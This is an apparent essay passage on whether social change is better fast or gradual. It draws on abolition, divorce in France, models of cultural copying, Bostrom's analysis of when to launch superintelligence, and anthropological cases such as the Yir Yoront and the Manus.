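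In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin question whether people copy such recipes blindly. Cooks who processed manioc because it tasted better would have a reason of their own rather than acting on faith. But taste alone could not explain the whole recipe if Henrich is right that the bitterness disappears before all the poison does.

The history of manioc in Africa shows how slowly such knowledge can accumulate. European traders brought the plant from South America several centuries ago without the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Many African communities developed good methods of their own, but cyanide from manioc still cripples people in some regions, mostly during droughts or wars, when people cut the preparation short. Chemists can now measure the cyanide in a bag of flour within a day. Once people know what to look for, they no longer need thousands of years of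 trial to judge a new recipe.

### Small steps without faith in tradition

The philosopher Karl Popper also recommended small steps, but his argument does not assume that tradition contains any wisdom. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that reformers will make mistakes and can learn from them only if they can trace each bad result to its cause. If they rebuild a whole society at once, they cannot tell which measures did the damage.

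Some of the Frenchwomen who divorced in the 1790s, for example, had husbands who had fled abroad as enemies of the Revolution. The Republic confiscated the property of these émigrés, and their wives divorced them to keep it. A deputy who looked at the rising number of divorces would therefore have seen the combined effects of the confiscation law and the divorce law. The new calendar, the war and the closing of churches may have affected marriages too.

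Reformers who follow Popper can try several measures at once and still separate their effects by varying the measures from place to place, as the kibbutzim did without planning to. To test two reforms, a government could introduce one in some districts, the other in a second group of districts, both in a third and neither in a fourth. Once the effects had appeared, it would have evidence about each reform and about the combination. The main threat to this kind of learning is everything changing everywhere at once. That can happen at any speed, but it is more likely if a century's worth of new norms arrives within a decade.

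### Whose experience counts

Mary Wollstonecraft answered Burke within a month, in *A Vindication of the Rights of Men* (1790). She argued that England's inherited institutions dated from violent and ignorant times and protected the property of the rich. She added that Burke's reverence for whatever was old would justify keeping slavery forever. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that the dead have no authority over the living, and that every generation has the same right to decide for itself. He also wrote that Burke "pities the plumage, but forgets the dying bird," accusing him of grieving for the French queen while ignoring the prisoners of the old regime.

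Paine's first point doesn't refute Burke's third premise, because a generation that is free to drop a practice may still want to know what it was for. Wollstonecraft's objection is more damaging. A custom that only some people could shape preserves mainly their experience. French marriage law is an example, since men made it and wives lived under their husbands' control. Plott reports that women sought divorce more often than men, even after Napoleon turned the law against them.

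Hayek's account has a related weakness, because a rule can survive without being good for the people who follow it, as foot-binding did for centuries. A practice that helps one group conquer its neighbours would also spread, even if it harmed the group's own members. A custom's age is some evidence that a society can survive with it, but much weaker evidence that it is just. Age is stronger evidence when, as with manioc, the people who follow the custom also suffer its drawbacks and would benefit from improving it.

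Defenders of the Revolution can also point out that divorce came back. The lower house passed bills to restore it four times between 1831 and 1834, but the upper house rejected them all. An 1848 bill was mocked so much that its sponsor withdrew it. In 1876, the deputy Alfred Naquet proposed a bill based on the 1792 law, and his colleagues laughed. He then toured the provinces giving lectures, switched to a narrower bill based on the Civil Code, and won in 1884. Veillon finds that no government since has seriously challenged the principle of divorce. In 1975, France restored divorce by mutual consent, 183 years after the revolutionaries first allowed it.

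Gradualists can counter that a small assembly legalised divorce during an invasion, before most of the public had considered it, and that its opponents later abolished it along with other works of the Revolution. The law that lasted was modest and followed years of public persuasion. England, which had no such revolution, let its courts grant divorces from 1858, a quarter of a century before Naquet succeeded in France. But England was mainly Protestant, and Protestants had fewer religious objections to divorce, so the comparison proves little about pace. The abolition did serious harm, because for 68 years the French could not leave even a violent marriage and marry again.

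### When copying earlier generations pays

Biologists and anthropologists have used mathematical models to study when it makes sense to do as one's predecessors did. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, invented an animal called the snerdwump, which lives in changing surroundings. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves how to behave, which costs effort and risk. Others copy a member of the previous generation, which costs little or nothing. The model then works as follows:

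1. While copiers are rare, nearly all of them copy an animal that found out for itself a generation ago. They get recent information cheaply, so they do better than the learners and multiply.
2. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older.
3. If every animal copied, none would notice when the surroundings changed, and copying would become worthless.
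4. The share of copiers therefore settles at the point where copiers and learners do equally well.

Let *c* be the cost of learning for oneself, as a share of what the right behaviour is worth. Let *u* be the chance in each generation of an upheaval after which the old behaviour is no better than a guess. If copying is free, Rogers's formula becomes:

*share of copiers = (c − u) ÷ (c × (1 − u))*

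The table gives the result when learning costs 40 percent of what the right behaviour is worth (*c* = 0.4).

| Chance of upheaval per generation | Share of copiers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 40% | 0% |

Suppose the chance of upheaval has been 5 percent per generation, and ten generations' worth of change now arrives within one. The chance of at least one upheaval rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and the share of copiers falls from 92 percent to zero. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) report a similar result from a range of models, in which natural selection favours keeping to copied behaviour when learning on one's own is burdensome or unreliable and when environments are "variable, but not too variable".

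There is some evidence that people behave this way. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, found that populations whose ancestors' climate changed more from one generation to the next attach less importance to tradition today. But Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, found that the study's computer code did not always match its description of the analysis. When they made the two match, the relationship became less clear.

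The models count against holding on to inherited norms when change is fast, because such norms become outdated sooner. But Rogers also assumes that a snerdwump can always find the right behaviour within its own lifetime, and that doing so uses up a fixed share of the benefit. Learning for oneself would use up far more if the norm concerned upbringing and took 20 years to show its effects. If the share rises from 40 to 90 percent, the formula predicts that 93 percent of the population will copy, even with a 40 percent chance of upheaval. Copiers then do only as well as learners, who keep a tenth of the benefit. People in this position follow outdated norms because they would be no better off inventing new ones.

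AI would help if it made learning for oneself easier, but it could also just make copying easier. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI system to a version of the model. The system learned from the whole population, and anyone could copy it without effort. In the long run, the population understood its surroundings no better than if everyone had learned alone. The system only passed on what people had already found out, and fewer people found out anything new. An AI system that made its own discoveries would be a different case. People can also copy more selectively. In one of Boyd and Richerson's models, copiers look at several other people and learn for themselves if none of them has the right skill. Under some conditions, these copiers do better than people who only learn for themselves, however common copying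 becomes.

AI is also more likely to upend some norms than others. Within a few years, it could make the norm that adults should earn their own living obsolete. But the custom of comforting a baby who cries at night depends on what infants are like, which AI does not change, so parents who follow their grandparents' example would be relying on experience that still applies.

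## The abolition of slavery and the cost of delay

The most serious objection to the argument from speed is that taking time to examine a change can itself do great harm, often to people who have no part in the deliberation. Wollstonecraft's example against Burke was slavery. While Parliament debated the slave trade, British ships went on carrying tens of thousands of Africans across the Atlantic every year.

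### The vote for gradual abolition

In April 1791, William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, first moved to end the slave trade and lost by 163 votes to 88. He tried again on 2 April 1792. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually", and the House of Commons passed the amended motion by 230 votes to 85. Dundas wanted to end the trade in 1800, but the Commons chose January 1796. A week after the vote on gradual abolition, Burke, who argued for caution, sent Dundas his own plan for phasing out slavery.

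The House of Lords then insisted on hearing evidence for itself, listened to a few witnesses and let the matter drop. In 1796 a new abolition bill passed its first two votes in the Commons but lost the third by 74 to 70, partly because some of Wilberforce's supporters stayed away. Parliament abolished the slave trade on 25 March 1807.

SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database of slaving voyages, gives estimates of how many people British ships took from Africa in each 25-year period. Spreading the figure for 1776–1800 evenly over its years gives a rough total for the period of delay:

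- 1792–1800: 748,612 ÷ 25 × 9 ≈ 269,500
- 1801–1807: 283,959 (the whole figure for 1801–1825, since the legal British trade ended in 1807)
- total: about 553,000 people

The same sum using Eltis's older estimates in *The Volume and Structure of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* comes to about 524,000. Both totals are probably too low, because the American War of Independence disrupted the trade early in the first period. Mullen (2021) also uses the database in *Henry Dundas* and counts more than 583,000 people from 1793 onwards, or over 100 a day. They made up almost a fifth of all the people British traders carried between 1628 and 1808.

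Historians disagree about how many of these people Dundas could have saved. Mullen calls him a "great delayer" who also opposed the 1796 bill and worked with the West India planters. McCarthy (2022) replies in *Bad History* that immediate abolition had no chance in the 1790s, whatever Dundas did. The king and the Lords opposed it, and Wilberforce later admitted that the Lords would never have passed it. Britain was also at war with France from 1793, and a revolt of enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had frightened many members of Parliament. McCarthy also cites the historian Dale Porter, who thought Dundas's plan would have ended the trade by 1800 if Parliament had carried it out.

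Mullen's total implies that British ships carried about 37,000 people a year from 1793 to 1800. At that rate, about 112,000 people would have crossed in the three years before the Commons' deadline of January 1796, which the gradualists had chosen themselves. About 471,000 people, four-fifths of Mullen's count, crossed after it. Many people would still have died under a gradual plan, but by this rough estimate most of the harm came from Parliament's failure to keep to any plan.

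### Elizabeth Heyrick and the gradualists

The Act of 1807 left slavery in place. Many abolitionists expected planters to treat enslaved people better once they could no longer buy replacements. But the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from about 775,000 in 1807 to about 665,000 in 1834, mainly because deaths outnumbered births on the sugar estates. In 1823 reformers founded a society for the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery. The government asked the colonial assemblies to make modest improvements, such as a ban on whipping women, but most refused or stalled.

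Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, answered the gradualists in her pamphlet *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition* (1824). Her position became known as immediatism, the demand that a recognised wrong end at once and not in stages. She argued that nobody who sees slavery as a crime can grant the criminal time to give it up. She also warned that planters could agree to gradual abolition in principle and postpone every step in practice, while the public lost interest in so distant a goal. She therefore urged people to act before Parliament did, by refusing to buy sugar grown by enslaved people. Women's societies took up her cause, and in 1830 the national society dropped the word "gradual" after a women's group in Birmingham threatened to withhold its money.

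The gradualists included sincere opponents of slavery, such as Wilberforce. They thought that enslaved people, whom owners had kept in ignorance and driven with whips, needed schooling and religious teaching before they could live as free workers. They also feared bloodshed like that in Saint-Domingue and doubted that Parliament would vote for anything faster. *The Benefits of Free Labor* (2023) describes parliamentary debates over whether freed people would work at all.

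Slavery prepared nobody for freedom, which weakened the case for delaying emancipation until enslaved people were ready. Owners had little reason to educate people they wanted to keep enslaved. The historian Thomas Macaulay wrote in 1825 that if people must wait for liberty until they become wise and good in slavery, they "may indeed wait for ever".

### Antigua and Jamaica

Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833, after a large uprising in Jamaica. On 1 August 1834 enslaved children under six became free, and all other enslaved people became "apprentices" who had to work for their former owners without pay for up to 45 hours a week. Field workers were to serve until 1840 and others until 1838. The owners received £20 million in compensation, and the people they had enslaved got nothing. Huzzey (2013), in *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation*, describes apprenticeship as regulated forced labour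 that Parliament adopted, despite abolitionists' protests, to ease the change for slaveholders.

A colony could skip this stage, and Antigua did. About 30,000 people there went straight from slavery to freedom. James Thome and Horace Kimball, two American abolitionists who toured the island in 1837, reported that people had spent the first day of freedom in church and that planters now preferred paying wages to owning workers. Both men wanted emancipation to succeed, but Antigua's sugar output did hold up.

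In Jamaica, magistrates sent disobedient apprentices to workhouses, where overseers flogged them or put them on treadmills. The English Quaker Joseph Sturge collected the apprentices' testimony in 1837 and helped lead a campaign against the system. Under pressure from London, the colonial assemblies freed all the remaining apprentices on 1 August 1838, two years before the field workers' terms were due to end.

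The British public could compare the two islands within four years, because the effects on adults appeared almost at once. Antigua did not need the preparation that gradualists had thought essential, and in Jamaica that preparation was brutal. But planters in Antigua could also manage more easily without slavery. The island had little spare land, so most freed people had to go on working for the estates, and employers could evict them from their cottages if they refused. Jamaica had more land, and after 1838 many families left the estates to farm for themselves. Sugar output fell by about half over the following years. Planters took the fall as a sign that emancipation had failed, but a family growing food on its own plot could reasonably see emancipation as a success.

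The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats emancipation as a series of experiments in living. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she argues that people are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected can help set up an experiment and interpret its results. Freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of their work. This won them more freedom than the principles of many white abolitionists would have allowed, and partly corrected racist beliefs about what Black people could do.

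This reverses part of the argument from speed. The people who knew most about slavery could not take a full part in the debate while they were enslaved, so postponing emancipation also postponed some of the deliberation. Another decade of discussion in London also could not have shown how free labour would work in Jamaica. However, Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes to judge a moral change by the process behind it, and to count it as progress if people reached it by learning something or by overcoming a bias. Fast and slow changes can both pass this test, so Anderson does not favour speed for its own sake.

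### "All deliberate speed"

American courts tried gradualism again in the twentieth century. The Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) that states could not segregate public schools by race. A year later, in a second ruling, *Brown II*, it told local courts to have Black children admitted to schools "with all deliberate speed". The justices mentioned practical problems such as buildings, transport and school districts, and set no deadline.

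Many Southern officials used the time to resist. One county in Virginia closed its public schools for five years rather than integrate them. In the eleven states of the former Confederacy, about 2 percent of Black children attended school with white children in 1964–65, and about 6 percent the next year. Federal officials then began withholding money from segregated districts, and in 1969 the Supreme Court told school boards to end segregation "at once". By 1970–71 the share was about 86 percent. The practical problems evidently took a few years at most to solve.

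Some of them were real, though. School boards often integrated by closing Black schools and dismissing their teachers and principals, and Black families had little say. Segregation was a known wrong, but people still had to work out which ways of ending it were better.

Martin Luther King Jr.'s *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) is the best-known reply to calls for patience. Eight white clergymen in Alabama had called his demonstrations "unwise and untimely". King wrote that Black Americans had heard the word "Wait" for years and that it had "almost always meant 'Never'". He argued that time is neutral and does not cure injustice on its own, and that people of ill will had so far used it better than people of good will. He intended his protests to create enough tension to force the city's leaders to negotiate. On this view, pressure for fast change can start deliberation when patience has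 failed to.

### Known wrongs and untested values

Heyrick and King both demanded that people stop doing something. People knew what slavery did to its victims, and free workers already lived in Britain and the colonies. By contrast, adopting a norm that nobody has lived by might create victims instead of relieving them.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that living under the worse of two norms does one unit of harm a year, and that people will know in 20 years which norm is worse. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed change is an improvement, and *R* the number of years it takes to undo a mistake. The expected harms are:

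- waiting 20 years: *p* × 20
- changing now: (1 − *p*) × (20 + *R*)

| Case | *p* | *R* | Harm of waiting | Harm of changing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a known wrong | 95% | 5 | 19 | 1.25 |
| Adopting an untested norm | 50% | 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Adopting an untested norm that is hard to undo | 50% | 60 | 10 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why immediatism does not carry over easily to new values. When a reform is as likely to do harm as good, waiting is slightly better, or much better if the reform would be hard to reverse. The calculation also assumes that people learn something while they wait. Unless some society tries the new norm, as Antigua tried free labour, people may know no more after 20 years than they did at the start.

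The people who delayed abolition also claimed to be uncertain, which weakens this reply. They said that nobody could know whether freed people would work or whether the colonies would survive. Some of this doubt was sincere, but the people who expressed it often profited from slavery or depended on those who did. In the early 1790s, at least 55 members of the Commons had West Indian connections, compared with about 30 committed abolitionists. Mullen reports that the planters' lobby spent over £2,000 defending the trade in 1792–3, twice what the abolitionists spent attacking it. The value of *p* in the table therefore depends heavily on who estimates it, and an enslaved woman in Jamaica would have put it close to 100 percent.

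People who ask for more time usually show whether their uncertainty is honest by how they use that time. In 1792 the Commons at least named a date for ending the slave trade, whereas the Lords asked for evidence and then hardly looked for any. Suspicion of interested parties can also be a reason to slow down. If a company stands to profit from a rapid change in how people live, its confidence that the change is an improvement deserves as much scrutiny as the planters' doubts did.

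### Lives lost by postponing AI

A similar objection applies to slowing AI down, even to give people time to think. About 170,000 people die every day, and very advanced AI might cure most of the diseases that kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

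His first calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence arrived safely, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone instead. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The limit is that high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

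Waiting may make the launch safer, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. Let *p* now stand for the risk of extinction from an immediate launch, *r* for the rate at which safety research reduces it, *m₀* for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m₁* for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is:

*delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*

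If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the formula favours launching at once. Some results are:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When risk falls very slowly, an early launch is often better because waiting achieves so little. If a 50 percent risk falls by a hundredth of its value in a year, waiting that year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of the people in the model die.

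The model's death rate overstates the present harm of delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. That is less than a third of the model's rate, which spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining years. With the real rate, the eight-month delay in the table becomes about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay in that case would probably still be years rather than months.

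In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study it directly. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the delay. He also notes that a pause could become a permanent ban, require oppressive enforcement, or drive the work to less scrupulous developers.

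Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, make the case with a simpler calculation. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 percent. If AI could otherwise have prevented the roughly 68 million deaths expected each year, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, over 8 percent of everyone alive, to reduce the risk by one percentage point. By the same calculation, a pause would on average save more lives than it lost if each year of it removed more than about one percentage point of risk, and many people who favour a pause believe that it would.

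The usual case for delay gives great weight to future generations. Extinction would prevent the good lives that people might lead over millions of years, so even a small reduction in risk could justify a long wait. Defenders of speed answer that AI systems might carry on civilisation after humans and lead valuable lives of their own, so the usual case relies on a preference for the human species. Critics reply that nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious, and that human descendants are much more likely to care about what people care about now.

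Other critics object to leaving out future people at all. They argue that most parents want the world to continue after their own deaths, and that under a rule that counted only the living, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future for a chance at its own survival. Bostrom accepts part of this. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the view he had analysed as the whole truth, though it might be one component of a better one. The paper makes no policy recommendation, but its critics expect people to cite it as support for rushing. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries about whether AI will kill him before he turns 65, calls the push for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

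The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient accepts the risk of an operation for herself, but a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone, including people who would refuse.

The deaths that Bostrom counts are as real as the deaths on the slave ships, but the remedy is much less certain. Parliament could have spared people from the Middle Passage by stopping the ships, and could have reversed that decision later, whereas developers would have to build something new that might kill everyone, which nobody could reverse. In the terms of the earlier table, superintelligence resembles an untested norm that is hard to undo, although waiting does far more harm here than it does for most norms.

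Bostrom's models also include only one benefit of waiting, a safer launch. If people used the time to consider how AI was changing their values as well, the best delay would be somewhat longer. Bostrom notes that specialised AI might bring medical breakthroughs without a full launch of superintelligence, which would make waiting less deadly. He estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does today.

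## The Yir Yoront, the Manus and the idea of future shock

The people of Antigua had good reason to welcome their sudden freedom in 1834. It is harder to tell whether speed did the damage in communities where outsiders brought sudden changes that nobody had asked for. The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp expected a supply of steel axes to destroy the culture of the Yir Yoront of northern Australia. Another American anthropologist, Margaret Mead, thought that the Manus of New Guinea had changed almost their whole way of life within a few years and were better off for it. Later researchers disputed both accounts.

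### The axe and the social order

The Yir Yoront lived by hunting, fishing and gathering on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula. Sharp's *Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians* (1952) describes them as he found them in the mid-1930s. His language is dated. He calls his hosts "natives" with an "old stone age" technology, although they were his contemporaries, and jokes about cattlemen who left tobacco beside the bodies of people they had shot.

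Only adult men made stone axes. They found wood, bark and gum nearby, but the stone came from quarries 400 miles to the south. Chains of trading partners passed it north and sent spears tipped with stingray barbs south in return. A Yir Yoront man gave a dozen spears for one axe head, while a man 150 miles further south could get one for a single spear. Most of this trade took place at the big dry-season gatherings for initiations and other ceremonies, and it gave people a reason to attend.

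Women used the axe more than men did, mainly to cut firewood, but they had to borrow it. A wife asked her husband, and an unmarried woman or a young man asked a father or older brother. A young man never asked his mother's brother, who might become his father-in-law. Every loan reminded both people which of them ranked higher, and a woman would say "your axe" or "his axe", but never "my axe".

The axe also had a place in religion. The Yir Yoront belonged to about two dozen clans, each with its own totems, which were animals, objects and activities that myths linked to the clan's ancestors. The stone axe was a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. People believed the world was as the ancestors had left it and ought to stay that way. They knew tribes 45 miles to the north had bark canoes, and they had the materials to make their own. But their ancestors had not had canoes, so they kept swimming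 across crocodile-infested water with the help of a log.

In 1915 Anglican missionaries settled three days' walk from the Yir Yoront. They sold steel axes, paid for work with them and gave them away at Christmas. Women, young men and even children got them, as well as older men. The older men remembered how violent white people could be and tended to avoid the mission, so some of them still had stone axes when their wives and sons had steel ones. A husband might now have to ask his wife to lend him an axe that she called her own. Trading partnerships weakened and the gatherings became duller. Some men prostituted their wives to near-strangers for steel.

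The Yir Yoront had no myth to explain the steel axe. They assigned white people's goods to the Corpse clan, because ghosts were white and white people had brought death, but an axe of any kind seemed to belong to the Iguana clan. Sharp expected such puzzles to multiply until people stopped believing the myths. He foresaw a "mental and moral void", the collapse of the whole culture and perhaps the extinction of the people.

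Sharp admitted that many other changes came at the same time and that he could not separate their effects. He also treated the new independence of women and boys as part of the breakdown, but he reported that they accepted it readily, and a Yir Yoront wife might have judged it differently.

### What Taylor found

In 1968 the anthropologist John Taylor began work at Edward River, a mission founded 30 years earlier, to find out what had happened to the Yir Yoront. Some of them lived there among about 280 people from several neighbouring groups. The church had baptised some 270 people at the mission, which seemed to fit Sharp's view that missionaries could fill the void. But Taylor reports in *Goods and Gods* that adults and children could name their main totems without hesitation, and he could match some of their sacred sites to maps that Sharp had drawn. Women still had to borrow axes from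 the men who owned them.

People had kept their myths by adding to them. In one story, two brothers set fire to a huge grass hut full of sleeping guests. Someone appears to have added a passage about the survivors. Those who jumped out first were white people, those a little burnt were Chinese or of mixed descent, and those more badly burnt were the ancestors of other Aboriginal people and of Torres Strait Islanders. Taylor remarks that the passage accounts for all the races in four sentences. People also identified the Christian God with Poonchr, an ancestral being in the sky. They felt no need to explain every foreign object themselves, because they assumed white people had the right "story" for it. When drinking caused trouble, they complained that they did not have the story for alcohol yet.

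Taylor thinks Sharp went wrong by generalising from a single clan. Sharp listed more than 220 totems for a clan of about 40 people, including shame, sores and blood vessels. If the other 25 clans he studied had as many, the system would have covered some 5,000 things and left little room for anything new. Taylor could not find any lists nearly that long. In his view, totems mark mythical events at particular places and justify each clan's claim to its land. Such a belief system can survive the arrival of a steel axe that nobody has classified.

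Taylor's study is a good but incomplete test of the prediction, because the rest of the Yir Yoront lived at another mission, 65 kilometres to the south, where contact had begun earlier. Not everything had survived at Edward River either, where the last big initiation ceremony took place in 1946. By 1988 the community suffered from widespread alcohol abuse, fights that often ended in killings, rape, and neglect of children and old people, and Taylor saw no remedy in tradition. Sharp was wrong about the collapse of belief, but a community can keep its beliefs and still be in serious trouble.

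Steel axes had different effects elsewhere. Métraux's *The Revolution of the Ax* describes how the ethnographer Allan Holmberg gave them to some of the Siriono of eastern Bolivia and observed the effects. The Siriono could gather half a dozen palm hearts in the time it had taken to get one, and soon had surplus crops to trade. They also collected enough honey to brew a lot of mead, and drunken quarrels over who had received axes broke up the band. The Tupari of Brazil, by contrast, told another ethnographer that axes had made them get on better because nobody went hungry any more. But they had earned the axes by working as rubber gatherers, and they brought home diseases that killed many of them.

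### Paliau's New Way

Mead first studied the Manus, a seafaring people, in 1928 with the anthropologist Reo Fortune. They worked in a village where the houses stood on stilts over a lagoon. *Paliau Movement* (Smith, 2025) draws on their research to describe how marriage dominated the economy. The bride's family gave food and the groom's gave valuables such as ornaments of shell and dogs' teeth, in exchanges that lasted for years. Young couples began married life in debt to the relatives who had paid. Each household also kept the skull of a dead kinsman, whose ghost protected the family and punished wrongdoing with illness.

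When Mead returned in 1953, the villagers had moved ashore, joined with former rivals, given up the exchanges and the household ghosts, and set up a council. In *New Lives for Old* (1956), Mead credits the war and one man with much of this change.

The Japanese drove out the Australians who governed the islands, and the Americans then drove out the Japanese. About a million American troops passed through a base in Manus, roughly 70 for each of its 13,000 to 14,000 inhabitants. In Mead's account, as summarised in Worsley's *Margaret Mead* (1957), the islanders admired the Americans' abundant supplies and generosity, and found them more democratic and humane than the white people they had known before the war. They began to want a different life for themselves.

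Paliau Maloat, who was born on the small island of Baluan, had risen to be the highest-ranking indigenous member of the colonial police. He had long thought the marriage exchanges foolish. He saw people exhaust themselves for them, run short of food and fall ill, and he attributed the illness to hunger and fatigue, though others blamed ghosts. In October 1946 he came home and proposed what he called the New Way. People from the coast, the islands and the interior would live together in larger villages, men and women would be equals, and the exchanges and hereditary ranks would end. About 5,000 people joined his movement, and they modelled their new villages on American army camps.

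Paliau's followers therefore made most of these changes in about seven years. As with foot-binding, some of the criticism came before the change. Paliau had worked out his objections to the exchanges long before he had the standing to act on them.

### Changing everything at once

Mead concluded from this case that rapid change can work better than piecemeal change. She reasoned that a society's customs support one another, so when people change only one, the others pull them back to the old way or clash with the new one. People taking up a new kind of work, for example, may find it easier if they also change their houses, clothes and food, because nothing around them then prompts the old habits.

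A small model shows the logic. Suppose a way of life consists of four customs, concerning housing, marriage, work and religion, and that each has to fit the other three. That makes six pairs. A pair clashes when one custom in it is old and the other is new:

| Customs replaced | Pairs that clash |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 |

If people replace four customs one at a time, five years apart, they live with at least three clashes between old and new customs for 15 years. If they replace all four in one year, they avoid nearly all of this. On this reasoning, the Yir Yoront were stuck partway through the change, with new axes and an old system of rank, trade and myth.

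The model also shows that Mead had to assume the new customs would fit one another, even though nobody may have lived by that combination before. Popper's point about tracing bad results to their causes also applies. The saving is large only if every custom depends on every other, which Sharp also assumed when he predicted that one new tool would bring down a whole culture. Taylor's findings suggest that customs are more loosely connected, which would make piecemeal change less dangerous than Sharp feared and wholesale change less necessary than Mead thought.

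Worsley objected that the Manus case offered few lessons for other places, because the impulse to change came from outside and hardly any other community would ever meet so many foreigners in proportion to its size. He also complained that Mead did not explain what a change of "whole pattern" meant in practice.

The most damaging criticism concerns an episode that Mead treated as an aberration. In February 1947, a few months after Paliau began his movement, a man named Wapei announced that the dead would return within days and bring the goods that white people enjoyed. Villagers stopped fishing and gardening, shook violently and threw their possessions into the sea. Some of these seafarers destroyed their canoes. Wapei had asked his brothers to behead him if the prophecy failed, and when the second promised Sunday passed without a miracle, one of them did. The excitement, which people called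 "the Noise", spread to other villages and died out within three months.

Mead preferred to see Paliau's programme as steady social reform, but Worsley points out that late in her book she conceded that the fervour of the Noise had helped the whole group accept the new pattern. *Like Fire* (Schwartz and Smith 2021) goes further and argues that she failed to see how much the hope of a miracle had encouraged the movement. Theodore Schwartz was one of her assistants in 1953, when villagers were secretly talking with the dead again and gathering old bones for new cemeteries so that the ancestors could return. They hid this from Mead, who left in December. Her other assistant, Lenora Shargo, heard about it the following March.

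The Manus had broken with their past less completely than Mead believed. Many still expected the dead to bring them prosperity, much as they had once expected household ghosts to. Smith thinks such hopes were probably essential to Paliau's success. But the reforms were real, and people kept living in the new villages after the miracles failed to happen.

Feedback delay also affects observers, and both anthropologists judged early. Sharp met the people he wrote about some 20 years after the mission opened, and Mead saw the New Way when it was seven years old.

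### Toffler and the life-change scale

The American writer Alvin Toffler made the general case that rapid change is itself harmful. He coined the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article, "The Future as a Way of Life", and developed the idea in his best-selling book *Future Shock* (1970). The term refers to the stress and disorientation of going through too much change in too short a time. He based it on "culture shock", the confusion of a traveller in a strange country, but people whose own society has changed cannot go home as a traveller can. Toffler held that the rate of change has effects of its own, which are sometimes more important than those of its direction, so even a series of improvements could cause future shock.

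Toffler needed evidence that change as such makes people ill, and he relied heavily on a scale that the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had published in 1967. They asked nearly 400 people how much readjustment each of 43 events would require, whether or not the event was welcome. Marriage served as the reference point, with 50 points. Some of the other scores were:

| Event | Points |
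|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | 100 |
| Divorce | 73 |
| Losing a job | 47 |
| Pregnancy | 40 |
| Changing to a different line of work | 36 |
| Outstanding personal achievement | 28 |
| Moving house | 20 |

The total for the past year is supposed to predict illness. A woman who marries, becomes pregnant, takes up a new career, wins a prize and moves house scores 174. A woman who gets divorced and loses her job scores 120 for those two events. If Toffler was right, the first woman should be more likely to fall ill.

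Rahe and two colleagues tested the idea on more than 2,500 American sailors, comparing their recent life changes with their illnesses over the following months at sea. Toffler reported that the tenth of the men with the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the tenth with the least. But the correlation across all the men, published in 1970, was only 0.118, so differences in life change accounted for about 1.4 percent (0.118 squared) of the differences in illness. Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening reviewed the field in *Science* in 1976 and found that correlations were typically below 0.30, which corresponds to at most 9 percent.

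Even these figures may be too high, because several items on the scale, such as changes in sleeping and eating habits, can be early symptoms of an illness rather than causes. A more serious problem for Toffler is that the harm seems to depend more on the kind of change than on the amount. In 1978 Irwin Sarason and colleagues published a questionnaire on which people marked each event as good or bad. Bad changes were associated with anxiety and depression, while good ones mostly were not.

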